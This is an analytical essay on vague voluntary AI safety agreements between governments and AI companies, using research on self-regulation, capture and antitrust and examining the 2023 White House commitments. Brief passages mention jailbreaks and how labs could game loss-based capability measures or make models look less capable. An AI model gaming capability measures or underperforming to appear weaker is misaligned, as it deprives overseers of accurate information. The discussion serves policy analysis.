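# Vague agreements between governments and AI firms, and what self-regulation in other industries suggests about them

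## What makes a regulatory agreement vague

A regulatory agreement is one that the firms in an industry make, either with a government or only among themselves, about how they will behave. It is vague if its wording leaves open what the firms must do to keep it, by when, or who decides whether they have. Governments and AI companies have signed a series of regulatory agreements, from a set of White House commitments in July 2023 to a one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. Most consist of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that a firm makes, often to a government, though no law requires them. Chemical makers, drug companies, financial firms and operators of nuclear plants made the same kind of promises decades earlier, so there is a long record of how such promises turn out.

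### Five gaps

Suppose an AI company is about to release a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability available, such as the newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The company could promise to test before release whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish the result by 1 March, or it could promise to "adopt robust controls". Anyone could check on 2 March whether the company had published the result, but there would never be a date on which an outsider could say it had broken its promise about robust controls. The September accord uses similar wording, committing its signatories to "robust internal controls", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

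An agreement can be vague on any of five points. The testing promise is specific on more of them than the promise of robust controls, but neither sets a consequence for a breach.

| Point | Promise to test and publish | Promise of robust controls |
|---|---|---|
| Action: what the firm must do | Test for one named ability and publish the result | Open; a "control" could be a software limit, a training course or a committee |
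| Standard: how well the firm must do it | Mostly open; no method and no pass mark | Open; "robust" has no measure |
| Deadline: by when | Before release for the test, 1 March for the result | Open |
| Judge: who decides whether the firm kept its word | No named judge, but publication lets outsiders look | Open |
| Consequence: what a breach costs | Open | Open |

A company could keep even the testing promise by running a weak test and publishing a reassuring result. One way to prevent this is to specify the test method. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives, as an example of a specific rule, a requirement that developers evaluate their systems for dangerous capabilities "following the protocol set forth in" a named document. The quality of the standard then depends on the quality of the protocol.

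An agreement can also be specific on one point and vague on others. In December 2026 the six signatories of the September accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, nobody knows what consequence, if any, a company will face for missing the dates. LaCasse also describes a newer agreement that is vague on almost every point, the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed after a meeting with King Charles III. They commit developers to models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", a phrase that states an aim without a test, date or judge.

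Of the five, the judge probably matters most, because a judge with authority can fill the other gaps later. A judge who hears complaints about "robust controls" will eventually have to rule that one company's controls were robust and another's were not, and the next company can read the decision.

### Vague is different from voluntary

Whether an agreement is vague is separate from whether it is voluntary, though people often confuse the two because so many voluntary promises are vague. Plenty of binding law is vague too. Negligence law, for example, requires people to take "reasonable care" without listing what that involves. Voluntary targets can also be exact. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to join a voluntary programme with national goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, against 1988 levels. These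 figures left little room for dispute about what the goals were.

An agreement can be weak because it is vague or because it is voluntary, and the two problems need different remedies. Courts can interpret a vague law. But a firm can decline to join a voluntary agreement with an exact target, or leave when the target begins to cost money, and more precise wording would not prevent this. If an agreement is both vague and voluntary, clarifying it would still leave firms free to refuse or leave, and making it binding would still leave its terms unclear.

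### Rules and standards

Legal theorists analyze loose wording by contrasting rules with standards. "Do not drive faster than 70 miles per hour" is a rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Schuett and colleagues use these examples and call the two approaches rule-based and principle-based regulation. Policymakers decide what a rule requires when they draft it, but a firm decides, at least provisionally, what a principle requires when it interprets the words and acts. The regulator then checks whether the firm's conduct was consistent with the principle.

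*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, while standards cost more to use, because each firm has to guess what they require and each adjudicator has to decide afresh. A rule becomes cheaper overall once its savings per use add up to more than the extra cost of writing it. If the rule costs $10 million more to write and saves $100,000 per use, it breaks even at 100 uses. A speed limit reaches that number almost immediately. A handful of companies that each release a few frontier models a year might take a long time to reach it, and by then the technology may have made the rule obsolete. There is therefore a reasonable case for loose wording in AI agreements, even if nobody is trying to avoid obligations.

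Besides cost, Kaplow considers how rules and standards affect behaviour. A firm that can cheaply find out what a rule requires is more likely to follow it than to follow a standard, which gets its content "only after individuals act". But a precise rule also prohibits some harmless conduct and permits some harmful conduct. Schuett and colleagues add that detailed rules can encourage box-ticking.

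*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how much detail a legal command contains from when it gets that detail. A standard gets its detail after the conduct it governs, and it can be very precise, though it is easily confused with an imprecise command. "No releases on Sundays" is a simple rule fixed in advance, while a regulator who waits until after each release and then works through forty detailed criteria is applying a detailed standard.

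A regulator can also learn about firms' costs by waiting to set a requirement. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* models a regulator who does not know what compliance costs each firm. Under a standard, firms act first, based on what they expect the regulator to require. The regulator infers their costs from those actions and then sets the requirement. Firms that guessed wrong pay to adjust, so standards look better where adjustment is cheap. In AI, the cost of adjustment varies. A company can rewrite an internal policy in a week, but withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products is much harder.

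Schuett and colleagues recommend that frontier AI regulation start mostly with principles and move toward rules as knowledge grows, because the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are young, and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. Their recommendation comes with conditions. The principles should be mandatory, regulators and third parties should monitor compliance closely, and governments should urgently build the expertise to do so. They want this monitoring because they assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

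A typical vague agreement lacks those conditions. "Reasonable care" means something fairly definite to a surgeon because courts have applied it to earlier surgeons. A standard becomes more definite when a court or regulator applies it. If an agreement names neither, "robust controls" continues to mean whatever each signatory has decided to do. Defenders of loose AI agreements who appeal to the flexibility of legal standards are citing a benefit that depends on having a judge to apply them.

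### From self-regulation to direct regulation

How precise rules are is separate from who writes them and who can enforce them. In self-regulation, an industry's own firms or their association write and apply the rules. The closest equivalent within a single AI company is a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example. In co-regulation, industry helps write or apply the detailed rules and a public authority can enforce them. In British broadcast advertising, for example, an industry committee writes the code, the Advertising Standards Authority rules on complaints, and Ofcom, the statutory regulator, can fine a broadcaster or revoke its licence. In direct regulation, the state writes and enforces the rules, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission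 does when it licenses power plants.

In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, Wong credits self-regulation with speed and flexibility, and cites law and medicine as professions where it has worked in many countries. But in many of those countries, a statute gives the professional body its power to bar members from practice, so the example is closer to co-regulation and is weaker support for self-regulation. Social media, which Wong counts among the less successful cases, went for years without any equivalent statutory power.

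A firm can also voluntarily let a government review its product. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes such review from independent self-regulation and from legal enforcement. According to the paper, review lets officials and companies exchange information, but accountability also needs standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare conduct with promises. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and has a stake in the argument, but its list is sensible and overlaps heavily with the gaps in the table above.

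Several forces decide whether a promise anywhere on this range has any grip.

A **background threat** is the prospect that binding law will follow if voluntary action fails. It works only as long as firms believe it. When the September accord appeared, the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

A **public backstop** is a public authority with legal power to step in when self-regulation fails. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about AI products without an AI statute. BBB National Programs cites the FTC's action against DoNotPay over its claims, which included advertising a "robot lawyer". Vague wording also weakens this backstop, because no one can show that a claim is false unless it is definite.

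**Outside verification** is checking by someone the firm does not control. A laboratory that tests a model and publishes its findings without the developer's approval clearly qualifies. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what to remove from Facebook and Instagram, is a doubtful case because, as Wong points out, it is legally independent but funded by Meta. Auditors whom a company chooses and pays raise the same doubt. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary for Federal News Network, argues that AI audits need rules of their own, partly because careless auditors can otherwise undercut careful ones. Auditors stand to gain from such rules, but the pressure to lower prices and rigour is real.

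A **sanction** is a penalty for a breach, such as a fine, expulsion, bad publicity or loss of a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House's AI task force warned companies in October 2026 that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". This is a threat of a sanction, but the phrase doesn't specify which one.

**Free riding** means benefiting from an industry promise without keeping it. If five AI companies delay their releases for safety testing and a sixth quietly skips those tests, the sixth reaches the market first and still benefits from the public's trust in the group. Vague terms make this easier because the sixth company can say that its thinner testing also counts.

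**Regulatory capture** is the steering of regulation toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. Wong describes one way this can happen without bribery. Companies write a code to suit their own goals, the code becomes normal practice, and lawmakers who lack technical expertise copy it into law.

### Whether the vagueness is deliberate

The wording of a vague agreement cannot by itself prove that the vagueness was deliberate, though critics often say it was and are sometimes right. Drafters also write vague terms because they are in a hurry, because nobody knows what the right requirement would be, or because they disagree and need a phrase that everyone can sign. When several companies and a government sign an agreement, their intentions may also differ. One may want room to evade, another may want a start of any kind, and a third may not have thought about it.

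Drafting history is the best evidence of whether vague wording was deliberate. In 1955 the US Supreme Court ordered the desegregation of public schools "with all deliberate speed". Thurgood Marshall, for the plaintiffs, had wanted "forthwith", and a surviving draft by Justice Felix Frankfurter has the looser phrase in its place. This shows that the drafters had a firmer word available and chose not to use it. Voluntary agreements rarely leave such a public record. In a lawsuit over a contract, each side can often force the other to hand over drafts and messages, but an agreement that nobody can sue on leads to no such lawsuit.

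Without the drafts, the explanations can still be compared, because each predicts something different. If the vagueness was deliberate, it should be selective. Haste is a poor explanation for a text that is exact about what the government will give the companies but vague about what they owe in return, and a worse one if a signatory later resists every attempt to clarify it. If the parties were rushed, vague terms should appear throughout, even where no one gained from them, and the parties should fix them later without much dispute. If the parties didn't know enough to be precise, independent experts writing at the same time should have been no more precise, and the terms should sharpen as the science improves. This last explanation has some force for frontier AI, where accepted tests for many dangers did not exist when companies made their first promises. It has less force for deadlines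 and consequences, since setting a date doesn't require a science of AI safety.

Disagreement is the easiest cause of vagueness to recognise. The rival drafts are each fairly exact, the final phrase is wide enough to cover both, and the signatories then explain the same words differently to the press. Parties who choose a phrase to cover a disagreement are being vague on purpose, but they may still intend to honour the agreement. An accusation of bad faith therefore needs evidence that they chose the loose wording to escape an obligation, not just that they chose it deliberately.

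Outside evidence can't always show why an agreement is vague. The September accord, for example, had no dates until about nine weeks after it was signed. The drafters may have been rushed and left the details for later, or the companies may have wanted to hold the ceremony first and bargain afterwards.

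## Why both sides can prefer loose terms

Drafts are rarely public, but outsiders can work out what each signatory stood to gain from loose wording. Economists have studied this question since the 1990s, mostly in pollution control, where voluntary agreements are common. The US Environmental Protection Agency alone listed 62 voluntary programmes in 2008.

### Bargaining under the threat of a law

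The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) and their related working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). A regulator and a firm bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, a legislature may impose a limit, and both sides know the probability that it will. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law (its cost multiplied by its chance of passing). The regulator compares the benefits in the same way. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to leaving the decision to the legislature.

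*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a case in which firms act first and nobody bargains. Consumers would have to pay to organise and lobby for a law, so firms cut pollution just enough that the further improvement from a law is no longer worth that cost.

An invented example combines the two ideas. A law would cost firms 100 and bring the public benefits worth 80. It has a 30 percent chance of passing if the government pushes for it, which would take 10 units of political effort. Firms offer a pledge that would cost them 10 and bring the public benefits worth 8. If the government accepts, it stops pushing for the law, and the law's chance of passing falls to 10 percent. If the law passes anyway, its costs and benefits are added to the pledge's.

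| | No pledge | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' expected cost | 30% of 100 = 30 | 10 + 10% of 100 = 20 |
| Public's expected benefit | 30% of 80 = 24 | 8 + 10% of 80 = 16 |
| Government's payoff (public benefit minus its own effort) | 24 − 10 = 14 | 16 |

The firms save 10 and the government gains 2, so both sign. The public loses 8.

This result depends on who bears the 10 units of effort. If they are a minister's lost goodwill with donors, the public has no reason to care about them. If they are taxpayers' money or campaigners' time, they count as a loss to the public too, and the pledge raises the public's total from 14 to 16. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, consumers bear the burden of the fight themselves, so a pledge that persuades them not to fight can leave them better off.

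The law in the example also costs firms more than it is worth to the public, so anyone who counts the firms' costs as society's would want it to fail. Suppose instead that the law is worth 150 to the public and the pledge 15. The law is now clearly worth having, and the public's loss from the pledge grows to 15. A government would accept the pledge only if pushing for the law took more than 15 units of effort.

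Firms gain only if the fall in the law's chance of passing is larger than the pledge's cost as a share of the law's cost. The public gains only if that fall is smaller than the pledge's benefit as a share of the law's benefit. In the original example both shares are 10 percent, so no fall can benefit both sides. Both can gain only if the pledge gives the public more benefit than the law does for each unit of cost to firms. For example, a pledge that costs firms 10 might bring the public 20 if firms know cheaper ways to reduce the harm than the law would prescribe. The public then expects 28 instead of 24, with 20 from the pledge and 8 from the chance that the law still passes. The firms still expect to pay 20 instead of 30.

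A weak threat of legislation produces only a weak pledge. If the law has a 3 percent chance of passing, its expected cost to firms is 3, so they will refuse to spend 10 even to remove the threat entirely. At the original ratio of benefit to cost, the public could get at most 2.4 from a pledge. If the chance is 60 percent, firms would pay up to 60. Segerson and Miceli find that a more probable law generally leads to a stronger agreement, and that a sufficiently probable one makes the best possible level of abatement achievable, though not certain. With several firms, free riding can prevent any agreement. Maxwell and colleagues offer some evidence for the threat effect, finding that firms cut toxic releases when membership of conservation groups rose. But membership is an imperfect measure of the threat of regulation, because conservationists are also customers who can punish a polluter directly.

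The pledge can also weaken the threat of legislation that prompted it. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator that chooses how hard to push for a law. Each extra point of probability takes more effort than the last, and the regulator stops when another point is no longer worth the effort. Suppose the law is worth 80 and the regulator would push until its chance of passing reached 40 percent. If a firm acts early and delivers 20 of those 80, the law would add only 60. The regulator would then stop at 30 percent, assuming the effort needed for each extra point rises in proportion to the probability already reached. The firm enters negotiations facing a weaker threat and concedes less. In this model, early self-regulation makes society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows and better off when the regulator can only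 legislate. However, a similar model in which the legislature acts before the negotiation gives the opposite result.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. A loose agreement signed by all the leading AI companies may therefore reduce the demand for regulation more than a stricter promise from only one of them.

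### What governments gain

Officials have several reasons to avoid making a law. A US statute has to pass both houses of Congress. An agency can write rules under an existing statute, but it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them first, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. A voluntary agreement needs no vote, no comment period and hardly any budget. Resources' *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work* notes that governments mostly used such programmes for pollutants they had not yet regulated and for which legal authority might be hard to get. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, models voluntary agreements as weak tools that governments use when political opposition blocks a tax. In that case the agreement exists because the government's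 threat to legislate was weak, and criticising the officials who signed it would not produce a law.

R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. A loose agreement helps officials do both. When they sign it, they can announce that they have acted on AI safety. If a model later causes harm, they can point to the company's promise, and if a foreign competitor pulls ahead, they can say that they imposed no burden. Exact terms would protect them less, because if a company missed a deadline, people could ask what the government did about it.

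Loose terms also let officials decide later what the agreement means. Officials can adapt it to a new danger without returning to Congress, but they can also go easy on a favoured company or put pressure on an unfriendly one.

Governments are more willing to accept loose terms when they fear falling behind other countries. Böhringer and Rutherford describe governments in wealthy countries that hesitated to tax or regulate firms because they feared losing production and jobs. Several suspended plans for carbon dioxide taxes after industries campaigned for voluntary agreements. AI companies appeal to the same fear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission to the US government in which OpenAI argued that state-level rules could hinder American competitiveness and proposed a framework for "voluntary partnership" with federal agencies. Google asked for a federal law to override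 state laws on frontier models. Together, the two requests would replace those state laws with looser terms for companies.

### What firms gain

Delaying a law saves an industry money even if the law eventually passes. If the law would cost the industry 100 a year, an agreement that postpones it by two years saves 200. Vague terms prolong the delay because campaigners have no date on which they can declare the voluntary approach a failure.

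Firms also want room to change their methods. They may have found a better test than the one they promised, or the promise may have become expensive. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford writes that Google promised in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed that commitment in 2025. Because the promise was specific, Google had to withdraw it in public, whereas it could have left a promise to use AI "responsibly" on its website.

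Specific promises also carry more legal risk. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it does not have to prove intent. Investors can sue over a false statement that mattered to the share price if the company made it knowingly or recklessly. A broken promise is not automatically deceptive, since the firm may have meant it at the time. But "we test every model for biological risks before release" also describes what the company does now, and one untested release would make it false. Courts often treat general aspirations as puffery, meaning talk so vague or boastful that no reasonable person would rely on it.

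Two investor lawsuits show that specific public statements can carry more legal risk than vague ones. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled against shareholders of a health insurer that had advertised its commitment to integrity and legal compliance before Medicare officials penalised it for serious violations. The court found the statements too general for investors to rely on. Massey Energy, a coal company, had published accident rates as evidence of its safety record before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Investors alleged that the rates were false, and in 2012 a federal court in West Virginia let their case go ahead. The case settled for $265 million. A lawyer who knew both cases would advise an AI company to promise a general "commitment to safety" without including figures.

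Loose promises do not remove every legal risk. Wildeford points out that when courts in negligence cases decide what counts as reasonable care, they consider what similar companies do. If most AI developers come to test for a danger before release, a developer that skips the test is easier to call careless, whatever it promised.

Agreements between competitors may also break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a pact to hold back new models until a certain date resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions are a poor defence, since the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental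 Externalities*, notes that fines imposed by an industry body are likely to raise antitrust concerns and that competitors may not collectively boycott a firm. An association can therefore punish only members who accept the punishment, and those members can leave.

The terms that would make a pact effective, such as a capability limit, a date and a penalty, are also the evidence an antitrust plaintiff would look for. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown". The subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. US courts require facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour, so a signed text with exact limits would have made the subscribers'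 case much easier to argue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The antitrust risk is a good reason for vagueness in a joint agreement but not in a promise a company makes alone, because a company can decide by itself to test its models by a given date without restraining anyone else.

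### The public-interest case for leaving terms open

Some agreements should be loose, and the best argument for this comes from the theory of incomplete contracts, for which Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics. No contract can cover every situation, because the parties cannot foresee everything and a court cannot verify everything they care about. A testing rule written in 2023 for chatbots that answer questions would be of little use for agents that work for days inside a company's network.

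Exact terms can also make behaviour worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a measurable task draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may stop teaching anything the test leaves out. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston argued that if some important conduct cannot go into an enforceable contract, the parties may do better to leave open other terms that they could have specified. A government might, for instance, be unable to verify whether a lab's safety team has any real authority. If the agreement promises cooperation to any lab that passes ten listed tests, the government has to cooperate with a lab that passes them but ignores its safety team, whereas looser terms would let it refuse.

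A recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how hard it is to choose a good measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of capability and a basis for common safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. Under his proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed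 human ability, with safeguards required before each step, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

The proposal looks much more exact than a promise of robust controls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It is easy to game, and it misses much of what makes models capable because labs measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan uses. A cap on loss alone would create the problem that Holmström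 and Milgrom described with teachers, because it would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The labs also measure loss on their own private code, so their results aren't directly comparable. A lab could probably make its model look less capable by choosing code that is harder to predict. Measurement is still useful, but these problems suggest using several measures and having outside evaluators who can replace any that labs have learned to game.

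Another reason to wait is that regulators may learn which rule is right. Wildeford cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators built on them. For example, a regulator might have to choose between two safety tests, with an even chance of picking the useful one. If the useful test is worth 100 a year, the other is worth nothing, and the choice stands for five years, choosing now has an expected value of 250. The regulator could instead accept a loose agreement worth 10 a year, learn within a year which test works, and then require it for the remaining four. That would be worth 410 if the requirement follows and 50 if it never does, so waiting is better only if the chance of follow-through is above about 56 percent.

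But voluntary agreements can lower that chance, as the bargaining models show. The learning argument is therefore strongest when the agreement has an expiry date or when a law is already scheduled to replace it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that calls for more evidence are often a pretext for delay, and that AI companies influence much of the research that would supply the evidence. Waiting also works only if early failures are small enough to learn from, which may not be true for the most dangerous AI capabilities.

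As with legal standards, the benefit of open terms depends on who decides what they mean. In voluntary AI commitments, that is usually the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that labs define safety, evaluate themselves against their own definitions and revise their commitments unilaterally.

### Capture and consultation

People who are suspicious of these arrangements draw on capture theory. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires regulation and has it designed for its own benefit. The state can help an industry in ways that firms cannot, such as by paying subsidies, fixing prices and keeping out new competitors. A rule that costs five firms $100 million each gives them all a reason to hire lobbyists, but if it brings 100 million people $8 each, few of them will write a letter about it. *Law Proofing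 the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI.

Stigler was thinking mainly of rules that industries want. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which industry weakens or removes rules it dislikes. This kind is more relevant to loose agreements. Carpenter and Moss also ask for more evidence of capture than critics usually provide. A critic has to specify what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and caused the shift.

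Research on AI has so far documented influence better than capture in this strict sense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts' main worries were missing rules, weak rules and rules that favour some goals too heavily. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named the capture of academic research. These informed opinions cannot show how much any policy changed. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) mapped how AI companies try to shape regulation. Their methods include promoting the idea that regulation stifles innovation and hiring former policymakers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, told Holyrood that they could not draw a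 causal link between attempts at corporate capture and citizens' loss of influence.

Defenders of these arrangements reply that governments can consult an industry without surrendering to it. They argue that companies know things about their models that officials do not, and that a regulator who refused to ask them would write worse rules. The public record offers some support for this view. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and information requests about AI. Companies' comments contained less evidence than other groups' comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained the most evidence. The study covers only written comments, though, and companies have other ways to reach officials.

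A public comment process also lets rivals and critics see what a company asked for and respond to it. Private negotiations over a voluntary agreement leave no public record, so when AI companies edit a government's testing framework, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the edits corrected errors or removed obligations.

### Why some firms want exact, binding rules

Companies sometimes ask for enforced rules instead of loose agreements. Suppose two labs would each earn 50 if both spent three months on safety testing and 40 if neither did, because accidents would frighten customers away. A lab that skipped testing while its rival tested would earn 60 and leave the rival with 30. Each lab does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both end up with 40. A loose pledge would not stop them from skipping, but an enforced rule would, and it would be worth up to 10 to each lab.

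*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model where one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use. With well-chosen binding minimums, both companies earn more and the product is safer. A weak minimum imposed on the specialist alone can make the product less safe than no rule would, because the builder cuts its own investment in safety.

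Exact rules also bring certainty. A company that knows what the law will require in two years can plan its training runs and hire for the work. Exact rules can also appeal to large companies for a more self-interested reason, which is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A $20 million testing programme is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue and an impossible one for most start-ups. This is the barrier to entry that Stigler described. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator, and adds that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, might try to capture the regulator too.

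In November 2026 Amodei proposed binding legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Frontier labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their offices, and the government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Antitrust law gives companies a reason to prefer legislation, because competitors aren't allowed to agree among themselves to wait 60 days but can lawfully lobby Congress to require it. Somebody would still have to decide when a model is "much stronger", but a statute could give that decision to a regulator.

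"AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic would benefit from rules that restrained its rivals, but by Carpenter and Moss's test this shows only a motive. Critics would also have to show that the rules served the public badly. Much depends on which companies the law would cover. If it applied only to labs with the most capable models, most start-ups would avoid its costs until they came close to competing with Anthropic and OpenAI. The rules might then protect both the public and the incumbents.

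## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

An AI law had poor prospects because Republicans then controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. Officials still presented the commitments as a step towards one. A White House official told reporters that an executive order was coming and that the administration was working with Congress on a "legal and regulatory regime", according to Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023). The White House's September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments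 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls the commitments a "bridge to government action".

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* that the White House felt stymied by the split Congress and wanted to look as if it was doing something. She also thought the vagueness might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. Her account is compatible with the official one, and the bargaining models predict a weak pledge when a law is unlikely to pass.

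### What the companies promised

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers or misusers to find dangerous behaviour.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run it.
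4. Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop ways, such as watermarks, for users to tell whether AI made a sound or image.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop and deploy AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

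Commitment 4 says a company must offer "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for responsibly reporting weaknesses in its AI systems, or add those systems to a bug bounty programme it already runs. This is fairly easy to check, because anyone can look up whether such a programme exists. But the commitment doesn't list the weaknesses a programme must cover and gives only "unsafe behaviors" as an example, so a company can decide which flaws qualify. It also sets no minimum prize or opening date, and doesn't require companies to fix what people report. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

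Commitment 7 is much looser. In its heading, the companies promise to "prioritize" research, without saying over what. Under it, they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content. "Generally" means they don't have to do anything in particular, and "empowering" might mean hiring two more people or letting the team block a release. In the same sentence, they commit to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". Publishing a single paper would arguably advance privacy. Protecting children could mean stopping a model from generating abuse images or limiting how long a ten-year-old talks to a chatbot.

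Several of the promises mention particular models, and a scope clause limits these promises to generative models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company slightly behind OpenAI could therefore have released a series of models without having to test or report on them. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which made more sense for companies like Adobe and Cohere that were unlikely to overtake GPT-4.

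The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". This is a sensible way to avoid a gap before regulation and overlapping obligations after it. But "intend" describes a plan rather than a duty, and the clause leaves open whether a state or foreign law would count. The commitments also assign no one to judge compliance and set no penalty for breaking them. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

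### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues call the commitments' ambiguous wording a core source of the disagreement.

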